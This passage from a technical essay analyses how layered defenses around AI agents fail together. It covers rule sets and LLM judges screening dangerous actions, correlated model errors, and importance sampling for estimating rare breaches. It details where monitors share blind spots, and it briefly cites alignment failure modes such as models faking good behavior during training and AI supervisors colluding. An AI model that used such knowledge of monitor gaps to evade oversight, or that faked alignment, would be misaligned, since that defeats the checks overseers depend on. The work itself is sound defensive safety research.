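In this model, a developer can also improve every layer while barely improving the stack. Suppose further training lowers the miss rate on ordinary attacks from 1% to 0.1% in all three layers but doesn't change the miss rate on hard attacks. Each layer's overall miss rate falls from 1.49% to 0.6%, and the product of the three rates falls by a factor of 15. The true breach rate only falls from 1,251 to 1,250 per million. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in diverse software, where debugging makes each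 version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Training all the layers on the same public collection of attacks could plausibly have a similar effect on an agent's defenses.

### An experiment with 27 programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of independence. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that acceptance testing would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program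 that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas about 126 would be expected if each program failed independently at its own rate. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these two cases. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain such mistakes, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as the Eckhardt and Lee model assumes. They also cautioned that they had tested only one application, and the programs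 were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines.

Knight and Leveson's experiment became a common argument against using several versions, but it also showed that redundancy can help. When they combined the programs into voting groups of three, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably worse than some single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). The same paper also describes an experiment with software built to commercial standards, in which a second version covered for about 70% of the first version's failures. The conditional miss rate was therefore about 30%, which is a real gain but far above what independence would predict for good software.

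### Layers that fail on different attacks

Dependence can also work in the defender's favor. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate for methods A and B is

E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

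A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens when inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose we change the running example so that 1% of attacks are still hard for each of the first two layers, but no attack is hard for both. Each layer still misses 1.49% of attacks. Together they miss 198 per million, slightly fewer than the 222 that multiplication gives and far fewer than the 2,599 they miss when the same attacks are hard for both. With three such layers, the joint rate is about 2.5 per million, compared with 1,251 when the same attacks are hard for all three. Making the layers' misses independent would be enough for nearly all of this improvement. A network rule that blocks unapproved destinations and a classifier that reads text might come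 close to having no hard attacks in common, because clever wording doesn't help an attacker get past the network rule.

Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate different methods among versions for certain systems that need only one working version, as a layered defense does. For systems that need two working versions out of three, they found no simple rule free of conditions that nobody could verify in practice. In either case, choosing layers that look different only makes a low or negative covariance more likely, so the covariance still has to be measured.

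### Correcting the product with a single number

Reliability engineers usually allow for shared failures with a beta factor. Yang describes it as the probability, when one channel fails, that a common cause takes the others too. In its simplest form, for *n* components that each fail with probability *p*, the model assigns a fraction β of every component's failures to causes that disable all of them at once and treats the rest as independent. The joint failure rate is

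[(1 − β)p]ⁿ + βp.

With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, three layers jointly miss about 1,000 attacks per million, compared with one per million if they failed independently. A fourth layer would barely help, because the common causes would defeat it too.

In the running example, a tester who knew that two layers jointly miss 2,599 attacks per million could solve for β and get about 16%. The formula then predicts that three layers jointly miss about 2,450 per million, roughly twice the true rate. The estimate is too high because the model assumes a common cause always defeats every layer, while each layer in the example still stops half of the hard attacks. Overestimating the miss rate is at least cautious. When testers fit β to pairs of similar layers, the prediction for three can't be far too low, since three layers never jointly miss more attacks than two of them do. But testers need data on joint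 misses to fit β, so the beta factor can't replace that data.

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, tries to correct for correlation without joint data. *CivicShield* is a proposed seven-layer defense for government chatbots. For an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, Patil estimates from the literature that the four relevant layers miss 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, the last being human review. The product is 0.045%. Because several of the layers depend on interpreting the same language, Patil then interpolates between the product and the miss rate of the "worst" layer:

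P = P_independent^(1 − ρ) × P_worst^ρ.

With ρ between 0 and 1, this looks like a reasonable way to move from independence to complete correlation. In Patil's table, the joint rate is 0.8% for ρ = 0.3, 3.5% for ρ = 0.5 and 8.2% for ρ = 0.7.

These numbers are inconsistent. The joint miss rate can't be 8.2% if human review misses only 5%, whatever the correlation. With the weakest layer's 30% miss rate, the formula gives about 0.3% and 1.2%, not 0.8% and 3.5%. It could give those higher rates only if the weakest layer's miss rate were above 100%.

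The method would fail even with correct arithmetic, because ρ in this formula isn't the correlation one would measure between layers. In the running example, the measured correlation is 0.16. Putting that into the formula gives 13 breaches per million, about a hundredth of the true rate. The formula would need a ρ of about 0.71 to give the true rate, and one can find that value only by already knowing the true rate.

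Patil also derives an upper bound on the joint miss rate, based on how much information the layers' views of the input share. The bound fails for two copies of a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same input. If the filter misses 1.49% of attacks, the two copies together also miss 1.49%, but the bound is only 0.023% even with the overlap set to its maximum.

Patil also uses a beta factor in this derivation, and limits it to 0.15 because about one in eight attack families in the paper's taxonomy could defeat any detection mechanism. But β is a share of *misses*, which can differ greatly from a share of attack families. In the running example, the hard attacks are 1% of all attacks but account for a third of each layer's misses. Patil says that the estimates need empirical validation and proposes measuring how the layers' failures correlate, which would be much more useful than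 any of these formulas.

### Testing each layer on what the others missed

Conditional testing avoids the independence assumption. The tester gives the second layer only the attacks that the first one missed, and the third only the attacks that both missed. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the layers' miss rates is then exactly the overall miss rate.

With the running example's counts of 149 and 26, and 12 breaches at the end, the estimate is

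149/10,000 × 26/149 × 12/26 = 12/10,000.

The intermediate counts cancel, so the tester gets the same estimate, with the same precision, as direct sampling would give from the same attacks. A stage with *n* cases and *k* misses contributes approximately 1/k − 1/n to the squared relative error of the product. When these contributions are added over the three stages, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving a squared relative error of 1/12 − 1/10,000, or a relative error of about 29%. The stage results show how much each layer contributes in its place in the stack, which standalone tests can't, but they don't reduce the number of attacks needed to estimate the breach rate.

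Multiplying the layers' miss rates takes fewer tests than direct sampling only if the later stages get extra cases. With 1,000 suitable cases at each of the three stages, 3,000 layer tests would give a relative error of about 27%. Direct sampling would need about 11,000 attacks for the same precision, and the advantage grows quickly as breaches get rarer. But suitable cases are hard to find. Producing 1,000 attacks that the first two layers both miss takes about 385,000 attacks from the original distribution, many times more than direct sampling needs. One way around this is to copy runs that have already got past those layers, as splitting does.

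The extra cases must also have the right conditional distribution, which is the mix of attacks that would actually reach that layer. If the tester fills the third stage with fresh attacks from the original distribution, the third layer misses 1.49% of them instead of 48.1%, and the estimated breach rate drops from 1,251 to 39 per million. Using fresh attacks assumes that the third layer's misses are independent of the earlier layers' misses. Conversely, if the tester fills the second stage with variations on the few attacks that beat the whole stack, the tester will overestimate that layer's miss rate, because nearly all of those attacks will be hard.

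### Combining the stages' confidence limits

An upper limit on the breach rate can also be built from the stages. The tester calculates a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for each stage and multiplies the limits. The true breach rate can exceed this product only if at least one stage's true miss rate exceeds its own limit. If the chances of that happening are α₁, α₂ and α₃, the product is a valid limit with a confidence of at least

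1 − (α₁ + α₂ + α₃).

Multiplying three 95% confidence limits guarantees only 85% confidence in the result, whether or not the errors at different stages are related. The actual confidence is usually higher, because results at one stage often offset an unlucky result at another. To guarantee 95%, the tester can use a limit of about 98.3% at each stage.

For the counts above, the three limits are 1.8%, 25.1% and 68.1%, and their product is about 30 breaches per 10,000 attacks. Counting the 12 breaches in the same 10,000 attacks directly gives a 95% limit of 19. So when every case comes from the original 10,000 attacks, the direct limit is the better one to report.

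The stage limits become useful when later stages have more data. Suppose the third layer is much better than in the running example and stops all 26 attacks that reach it. The combined limit is then 6.5 per 10,000, which is still worse than the 3 per 10,000 that the rule of three gives when no attack gets through in a test of the whole stack. But if the third layer is tested on 1,000 attacks distributed like those that get past the first two layers, and stops every one, the combined limit falls to about 0.18 per 10,000, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

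Clustering among related attacks also weakens these limits, and the effect grows at each stage. If 10,000 attacks come from 50 families, the 26 that reach the third layer may come from only one or two, because most survivors belong to families that the earlier layers handle badly. The third layer's limit of 68.1% would then rest on one or two independent cases instead of 26. Even 1,000 extra cases might be worth only a few independent ones if they are variations on these survivors.

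## Do the safety layers around AI agents fail independently?

Yang tested the multiplication rule on layers that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set contains 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands and database changes. The miss rates come from the 560 that are dangerous enough to block.

Five layers judged every action. One is the set of 174 text rules mentioned earlier, from AgentTrust, an agent-safety tool that Yang also developed. The other four are general-purpose chat models used as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus. Yang requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 judged about half of the dangerous actions, so the Opus results combine the two versions. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the answer. Nobody rewrote the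 actions to get past the layers, so the results don't measure how well the layers stop an attacker who adapts.

The rules and Opus jointly missed about as many dangerous actions as the multiplication rule predicts. Alone, the rules missed 13.4% of the actions and Opus missed 10.5%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.4%, or about 8 actions, and the two layers jointly missed 7 (1.3%). Haiku 4.5 also missed 10.5% alone, so the same calculation for the two Claude judges gives 1.1%, or about 6 actions, but they jointly missed 29 (5.2%).

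The rules missed 12% of the 59 actions that Opus missed, close to their usual rate. Haiku 4.5 missed 49% of those 59 actions, nearly five times its usual rate.

### How many independent layers is a stack worth?

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

n = ln P / ln g.

Here P is the stack's joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The formula solves gⁿ = P, so *n* is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate *g*, that would miss as much as the real stack does. For Haiku 4.5 and Opus, both miss rates are 59/560, so *g* is also 59/560, and

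n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = (−2.961) / (−2.250) = 1.32.

The second judge is therefore worth about a third of an independent layer. In the running example, where 1% of attacks are hard for every layer, two layers are worth 1.42 independent layers and all three are worth 1.59.

The measure has a floor because the joint miss rate can't exceed the best layer's. The floor is ln(p_min) / ln g, where p_min is the lowest miss rate in the stack. It equals 1 if all the layers have the same miss rate and rises as the rates move apart. Yang also tested a crude blocklist that missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions. The floor for this blocklist paired with a judge is at least 1.83, so a score of 1.9 would be weak evidence that the two layers fail independently.

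The table uses a strict count, in which a layer catches a dangerous action only by blocking it. The figures above use a lenient count, in which sending the action to a human is also a catch.

| Stack | Joint misses, of 560 | Equivalent layers | 95% interval | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus + Sonnet 5 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.09–1.36 | 1.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 + Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.17–1.48 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet 5 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.27–1.63 | 1.17 |
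| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.29–1.65 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.44–1.90 | 1.13 |
| Rules + Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.60–2.16 | 1.01 |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.60–2.22 | 1.08 |
| Rules + Sonnet 5 | 14 | 2.03 | 1.75–2.36 | 1.09 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.75–2.53 | 1.06 |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 2.14–3.81 | 1.14 |

The other three judge pairs score between 1.30 and 1.34. A score above 2 means the pair's layers jointly missed fewer actions than independence predicts, but with so few joint misses, such a score could easily be due to chance.

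Every pair that includes the rules scores higher than all four judges together. Multiplying the four judges' miss rates predicts about 0.16 joint misses in 560 actions, but all four missed 19, more than a hundred times as many. The rules missed 2 of those 19, or 11%, compared with 13.9% of all the dangerous actions on the strict count. The sample is small, but the actions that all four judges missed seem to have been no harder than usual for the rules.

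The gap between judge pairs and rule-plus-judge pairs is fairly robust. When Yang collected verdicts again from a different set of Claude versions, the judge pairs scored 1.20 to 1.37 and the rule-plus-judge pairs 1.88 to 2.18, and the two groups' intervals did not overlap.

### Why accuracy alone doesn't show what a layer adds

Suppose a developer already uses the three Claude judges and can add only one more layer. Of the 32 dangerous actions that all three judges miss, the rules catch 28 and GPT-5.5 catches 13, even though GPT-5.5 has the lower overall miss rate on the strict count (9.8%, versus 13.9% for the rules).

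Yang repeated this comparison for each of the four possible stacks of three judges. In total, adding the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had missed, while adding the remaining judge caught 22. These totals count an action more than once if more than one stack missed it.

Improving one layer can also leave the stack no better. An extra pack of rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, a 20% improvement when that layer is tested alone, but it caught nothing that any stack of three judges had missed. Of the 17 actions that the improved rules newly blocked, 15 came from a collection of cloud and infrastructure commands, and all four judges had already blocked those 15.

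The pack also made the rules less independent of the judges, because the rules now caught more of the actions that judges catch easily while still missing the same ones that judges miss. The Eckhardt and Lee model predicts this effect when a developer improves a layer only on easy cases. Yang warns against generalizing from a single pack, but one counterexample is enough to show that a layer's own miss rate can be a poor guide to its value in a stack.

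The crude blocklist missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, yet it caught 9 that stacks of three judges had missed, again summed over the four stacks. The full rule set caught 86, so being different from the judges isn't enough either. A useful layer must also perform well on the actions that reach it. Yang therefore recommends choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then measuring the assembled stack.

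### The effect of counting escalations as catches

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and the rules depends on what happens to actions that a layer escalates to a human. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with 2 to 17 for the other judges and 3 for the rules. On the lenient count, which treats escalations as catches, the three Claude judges all miss the same 26 actions. GPT-5.5 catches 21 of these and the rules catch 22, so the two look about equally good. But 8 of GPT-5.5's 21 catches are escalations, which stop an action only if a human reviews and rejects it.

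This was one of five conclusions that Yang describes as reversing between the two counts, although most of them change in strength more than in direction:

- GPT-5.5 goes from by far the most accurate judge on the lenient count to an ordinary one on the strict count, as described earlier.
- Its misses correlate only weakly with those of the other judges on the lenient count, at 0.15 to 0.25. On the strict count the correlations are at least 0.33, in line with the other judge pairs.
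- In one of the three collections of actions, stacks of rules and a judge beat stacks of two judges by a statistically significant margin in 6 of 12 comparisons on the lenient count and in all 12 on the strict one.
- As a fourth judge, GPT-5.5 adds 21 catches on the lenient count and 13 on the strict one.
- Pairs that mix GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge seem clearly more independent than pairs of Claude judges on the lenient count. On the strict count, this advantage is about half as large.

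All five changes make GPT-5.5 look better on the lenient count. The correlations are weak partly because GPT-5.5 has so few misses left. It has 8 misses and Haiku 4.5 has 59, so the correlation between them couldn't exceed 0.35 even if Haiku 4.5 missed all 8 actions that GPT-5.5 missed. Haiku 4.5 missed 6 of the 8, a large overlap despite a correlation of only 0.25.

The lenient count is appropriate when a system has a reliable reviewer, and the strict count when the agent continues without waiting for the reviewer's answer. But escalated actions may also be harder than average for people to judge, so a reviewer's overall accuracy could overstate the protection.

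### What Yang's data can't settle

The rules and the judges showed no detectable correlation, but that doesn't establish that they fail independently. Yang tested this with the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the rules miss an action the judge missed by the odds that they miss one the judge caught. A ratio of 1 means the two are unrelated. A pair passed as independent only if the 90% interval for its ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed on the lenient count. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.31 to 10, so the two could tend to miss different actions, which would help, or the same ones, which could be very harmful. On the strict count one pair passed, but not after a correction for testing four pairs.

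Under a looser test, a pair passed if its correlation was below 0.30, the lowest value in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of jailbreak defenses. All four rule-plus-judge pairs passed. Yang discarded the test because GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 also passed, even though their odds ratio of 8.5 shows that they clearly do not fail independently.

This uncertainty matters more when each layer misses few attacks, because a small correlation then accounts for a larger share of the joint misses. The measured correlations between the rules and the judges range from about −0.03 to 0.05 on the strict count. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, a correlation of 0.05 makes joint misses about six times as common as they would be if the layers failed independently. A correlation too small to detect in 560 actions could therefore account for most of the breaches when the layers are strong.

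Yang also examined why the judges miss the same actions. One possibility is that some actions are hard for any judge. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the difficulty score and how escalations were counted. The data can't identify the true share, and the rest isn't evidence of a specific flaw that the judges have in common. Disguised commands, such as encoded ones, don't seem to explain the joint misses, since two judges missed them together less often than they missed ordinary commands together.

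The rules also do much worse on unfamiliar material. They missed about 6% on two collections, but Yang's team had tuned them on one and patched them after seeing failures in the other. On the unfamiliar cloud and infrastructure commands, they missed 52.9%. Even if the two layers failed independently, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer missed. On those commands, rule-plus-judge stacks did better than pairs of judges in only 1 of 12 comparisons on the strict count and in none on the lenient one.

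Yang also ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from RedCode-Exec, another team's collection. The rules missed 77% of the scripts, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 is the floor and 1 is full independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Adding the rules to a judge still gave more independent protection than adding a second judge, but the rules were only about halfway to full independence.

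### Do judges from different developers help?

Yang found that using judges from different companies did little to keep them from missing the same actions. A judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was tested on 431 dangerous actions and paired with each of the other four judges. Each pair was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers on the strict count. The DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 pair was worth 1.26 (interval 1.09 to 1.45), no better than two Claude models.

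Larger studies of other tasks also find that models from different developers make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models from other developers.

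Recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider group of six strong models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

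Hossain and colleagues found that the strong models did make quite different errors from five small open-weight models, with an average correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so adding them as extra layers might block many harmless actions.

Panels of judges therefore provide far less independent information than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Using the effective-sample-size formula that also applies to related red-team attempts, Kohli estimated that their nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. That figure applies to the average of the panel's votes, whereas a layered defense fails only when every layer fails. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their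 errors were independent. If each error were a missed attack, the nine judges would be worth about 2.6 layers by Yang's measure.

Difficulty for humans explained little of this. Kohli measured it by how much 100 human annotators disagreed on each item, and it accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for which items were hard for the small models. The average correlation among the strong models barely changed in one of their two collections of response pairs and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 in the other. Yang's much larger share came from measuring difficulty with other layers, mostly strong judges. Strong models may well have their own hard cases, which neither people nor weaker models would reveal.

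Tests that sort models by something other than their developer may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' answers together, after adjusting for length and character frequency. Pairs whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. This is a modest gain for a defense whose joint miss rate must fall by orders of magnitude.

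Judges can also miss the same errors because they all receive the same incomplete information. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into records of agents working with patient files and showed them to six judges from three model families. In some records, the agent skipped a required lab test but gave the same final answer. Judges that saw only the answer couldn't tell these records from the correct ones, and no other model could have either. With the full record, a combination of the judges and a rule-based checker detected 97% of the inserted errors. This supports Yang's case for mixing mechanisms, though Ghafouri's checker had the complete patient record and covered many of the kinds of error the study inserted.

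Ordinary code may share faults too if AI agents write it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Models from several developers wrote the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, using three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A developer who asks two coding agents to write two sets of rules should therefore expect some benefit, but less than multiplying their failure rates would predict.

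### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

The model inside the agent is a layer too, and developers often combine several techniques to make it behave safely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider seven such techniques and seven possible failure modes to examine whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often anything fails.

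Three inexpensive techniques have much the same weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and a third, called weak-to-strong generalization, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai argue that all three could fail if models learn early in training to fake good behavior, if checking an answer is no easier than producing it, if later training on a narrow task makes the model misbehave broadly, or if good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Advances in capability threaten them in different ways. People can't reliably rate answers far beyond their own abilities, while an AI supervisor may be too weak to guide a model that is suddenly much more capable. The two techniques that rely on AI supervision could also fail if the AI systems involved collude.

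Other combinations, such as AI debate with representation engineering, look more promising in theory. In AI debate, two models argue opposing sides before a human judge, while representation engineering directly changes a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai find only one failure mode that clearly affects both, which is that good behavior might not carry over to new situations. They consider six of the seven techniques vulnerable to it.

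These judgments aren't enough to estimate a joint miss rate, because each entry in the analysis records only whether a technique has a failure mode. Two techniques with the same failure mode might still fail on different inputs. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and it covers only ways of designing and training the model. It leaves out the monitoring and access controls that make up most of an agent's other layers.

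## How does importance sampling estimate breaches that ordinary tests almost never show?

Layers tend to miss the same attacks, so a tester has to run attacks through the whole stack to estimate its breach rate. If the tester samples directly from the real attack distribution, the stack stops nearly every attack. Importance sampling instead draws attacks from a distribution in which breaches are common and corrects the count afterwards. If a certain kind of attack is 50 times as common in the test as in the real distribution, each breach of that kind counts as a fiftieth of a breach.

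### The estimator and its variance

The breach rate P is the sum over all attacks of *w(a) · p(a)*, an attack's share of the attack distribution times its probability of becoming a full breach. Let *q(a)* be the share of attack *a* in the proposal distribution, which is the altered distribution that the tester draws from. The tester runs *n* attacks, sets *Bᵢ* to 1 if run *i* is a full breach and to 0 otherwise, and calculates

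estimate = (1/n) · Σ [w(aᵢ) / q(aᵢ)] · Bᵢ.

The ratio *w(a)/q(a)* is the importance weight. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals P. To see why, consider a single run. It uses attack *a* with probability *q(a)* and then becomes a breach with probability *p(a)*, so its expected contribution is

Σ q(a) · [w(a) / q(a)] · p(a) = Σ w(a) · p(a) = P.

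Any proposal cancels out if it meets the support condition, which requires *q(a)* to be above zero for every attack that occurs in the attack distribution and can succeed. If the proposal leaves out one of these attacks, that attack's term is missing from the first sum, and the estimate is too low on average.

Squaring the contribution of one run in the same way gives the variance of the estimate:

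(1/n) · [Σ w(a)² · p(a) / q(a) − P²].

Because *q(a)* is in the denominator, the variance is large when the proposal rarely draws an attack that accounts for much of the real breach rate.

### Drawing hard attacks half the time

In the running example, 1% of attacks are hard and get past all three layers one time in eight. The other 99% get through one time in a million. Suppose, for now, that the tester can recognize the hard attacks and draws them half the time. A hard attack then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

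In a test of 10,000 runs, about 5,000 use hard attacks, and about 625 of these become full breaches. Each of these breaches has a weight of 0.02, so together they contribute 12.5 in 10,000, or 1,250 per million, to the estimate. Ordinary attacks add about 1 per million on average, which brings the expected estimate to the true rate of 1,251 per million.

This test has a relative error of about 4%, compared with 28% for direct sampling with the same number of runs. It needs about 1,600 runs to reach a relative error of 10%, while direct sampling needs about 80,000, or 49 times as many.

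This assumes the tester knows how common hard attacks are. If they really make up 2% of attacks, their weight should have been 0.04, and the estimate is about half the true rate. More runs can't reveal the mistake, because the share of hard attacks is an input to the calculation.

### The ideal proposal

If the tester can change only how often each attack appears, the variance is lowest when *q(a)* is proportional to *w(a) · √p(a)*. In the running example, drawing hard attacks 78% of the time cuts the variance by a factor of 66 instead of 49. Some error remains because a hard attack gets through only one time in eight, and the tester doesn't control which time.

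A tester who could control everything random about a run could in theory remove the error. The ideal proposal would produce only runs that end in a full breach, in the same proportions as real breaches. Every run would then have a weight of exactly P, and a single run would give the right answer. But drawing from this distribution requires knowing every way the stack can fail, and calculating its probabilities requires dividing by P, which the tester is trying to estimate. In practice, testers therefore look for a proposal close to the ideal one.

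Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a paper from Columbia University, give a formula for how much a proposal loses by falling short of the ideal. Let *r* be the share of the proposal's runs that end in a breach. Let *D* measure how uneven the weights of those breaches are, as the square of their standard deviation divided by their mean. The squared relative error is then

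(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large if breaches are still rare under the proposal, and the second is large if their weights vary a lot. When the tester draws hard attacks half the time, 6.25% of runs are breaches, so the first term is 15.0. The second term is 1.2. Direct sampling weights every breach equally, but its first term is 798.

### Attacks that the proposal never draws

Suppose another 0.2% of attacks hide their instruction in an image, and every layer misses all of them. The true breach rate rises to about 3,251 per million. The tester doesn't know about these attacks and still draws hard attacks half the time and ordinary ones otherwise. The test still gives an estimate of about 1,251 per million, with an apparent relative error of 4% after 10,000 runs. The tester reports a 95% interval of roughly 1,150 to 1,350 per million, but the true rate is more than twice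 the upper end. More runs only narrow the interval.

A proposal that draws image attacks very rarely satisfies the support condition but is hardly better. If it draws one image attack in every 100,000 runs, each has a weight of 0.002/0.00001 = 200. In about 90% of tests with 10,000 runs, there is no image attack and the estimate is again about 1,251 per million. Most of the other tests contain one image attack, which raises the estimate to about 21,000 per million. The average over all tests is correct, so the estimate is unbiased, but almost no single test gives a result close to the true rate. Direct sampling would draw about 20 image attacks in 10,000 runs.

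Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, simulated a controller that keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push on it. The pendulum can fall to either side, and it falls about twice in 100,000 simulations. One of the proposals they tested had learned to push in only one direction, so it missed falls to the other side. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of only 5% of the true rate. Direct sampling produced about one fall per trial, and its estimates had a standard deviation of about 99% of the true rate. Someone who chose the method with the more consistent estimates would therefore have chosen the one that was 54% too low.

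Defensive mixing partly fixes this. The tester draws a fraction λ of the attacks from the original distribution and the rest from the proposal, then uses the combined distribution to calculate the weights, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 10%, a test of 10,000 runs contains about two image attacks on average, each with a weight of 10. There is still a 13.5% chance of drawing none, but most tests would now show that something is wrong.

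Importance sampling also doesn't make a test with no breaches more reassuring. If *M* is the largest weight, the true breach rate is at most *M* times the breach rate under the proposal. After 10,000 runs without a breach, the rule of three puts the proposal's breach rate below 3 in 10,000. With a largest weight of 1.98, this limits the true rate to about 6 in 10,000, twice the limit that direct sampling would give. The method saves runs when the tester already has a good idea of where the failures are, but it can't establish with fewer runs that there are none elsewhere.

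### What a tester can alter in an agent system

An agent's run depends on the choice of attack and on chance in the model's outputs, the environment and some layers' verdicts. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of these events, each given the events before it. A tester can change any of these probabilities and correct for the change by weighting each run by its probability in the real system divided by its probability in the test.

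Anything the tester doesn't change has the same probability in both distributions and cancels from the ratio. Delecki and colleagues show this for vehicles and aircraft. They alter only the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or an error in a sensor reading, so the weight contains only the probabilities of those disturbances and the tester can treat the controller as a black box.

The same cancellation applies to an agent's layers. If the tester changes the choice of attack or the outputs of the agent's model, the filters, judges and permission rules can run as usual. The tester doesn't need to know the probability of any of their verdicts, so the method works even with a judge that is available only through another company's interface. The layers will receive dangerous actions more often than in deployment, but they will respond to a given action in the same way.

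This works only if the layers are unaltered. If the judge is another copy of the agent's model, for instance, the tester has to leave that copy as it is. If an input filter adds a warning to the text that the model reads, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the tester has to include the warning when calculating the probability of the model's output.

| What the tester alters | What the weight contains | What the tester needs |
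|---|---|---|
| The choice of attack | The attack's real share divided by its share in the test | Both shares, but no probabilities from any model |
| The model's outputs | One ratio for every token the altered model writes | The probability of each token under the original and the altered model |
| The environment | One ratio for every altered event | A simulated environment and a realistic probability for each altered event |

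The tester can also alter the environment. Suppose a poisoned document normally comes first in the search results 1% of the time, but the tester puts it first in half of the runs. Those runs get a weight of 0.02 and the others get 1.98, the same weights as in the hard-attack example. If the tester combines alterations, their weights are multiplied.

In practice, the second row of the table mostly restricts that version to developers and to researchers who use open models. Outsiders generally can't alter a commercial model, and many interfaces don't give the probability of every token. Many models also write hidden reasoning before acting, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the weight must cover this reasoning even if the grader looks only at the final answer.

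### Why weights become erratic over a long run

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If the tester alters the model, the weight of a run is therefore a product with one factor per token:

weight = Π (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model).

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long run. If the altered model gives every token in a run a probability 1% higher than the original does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is 1/1.01^1000, or about 1/21,000. Another run may contain tokens that the altered model made slightly less likely, and its weight will be thousands of times larger. A few such runs can then determine the whole estimate, a problem statisticians call weight degeneracy.

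The usual measure of it is another kind of effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

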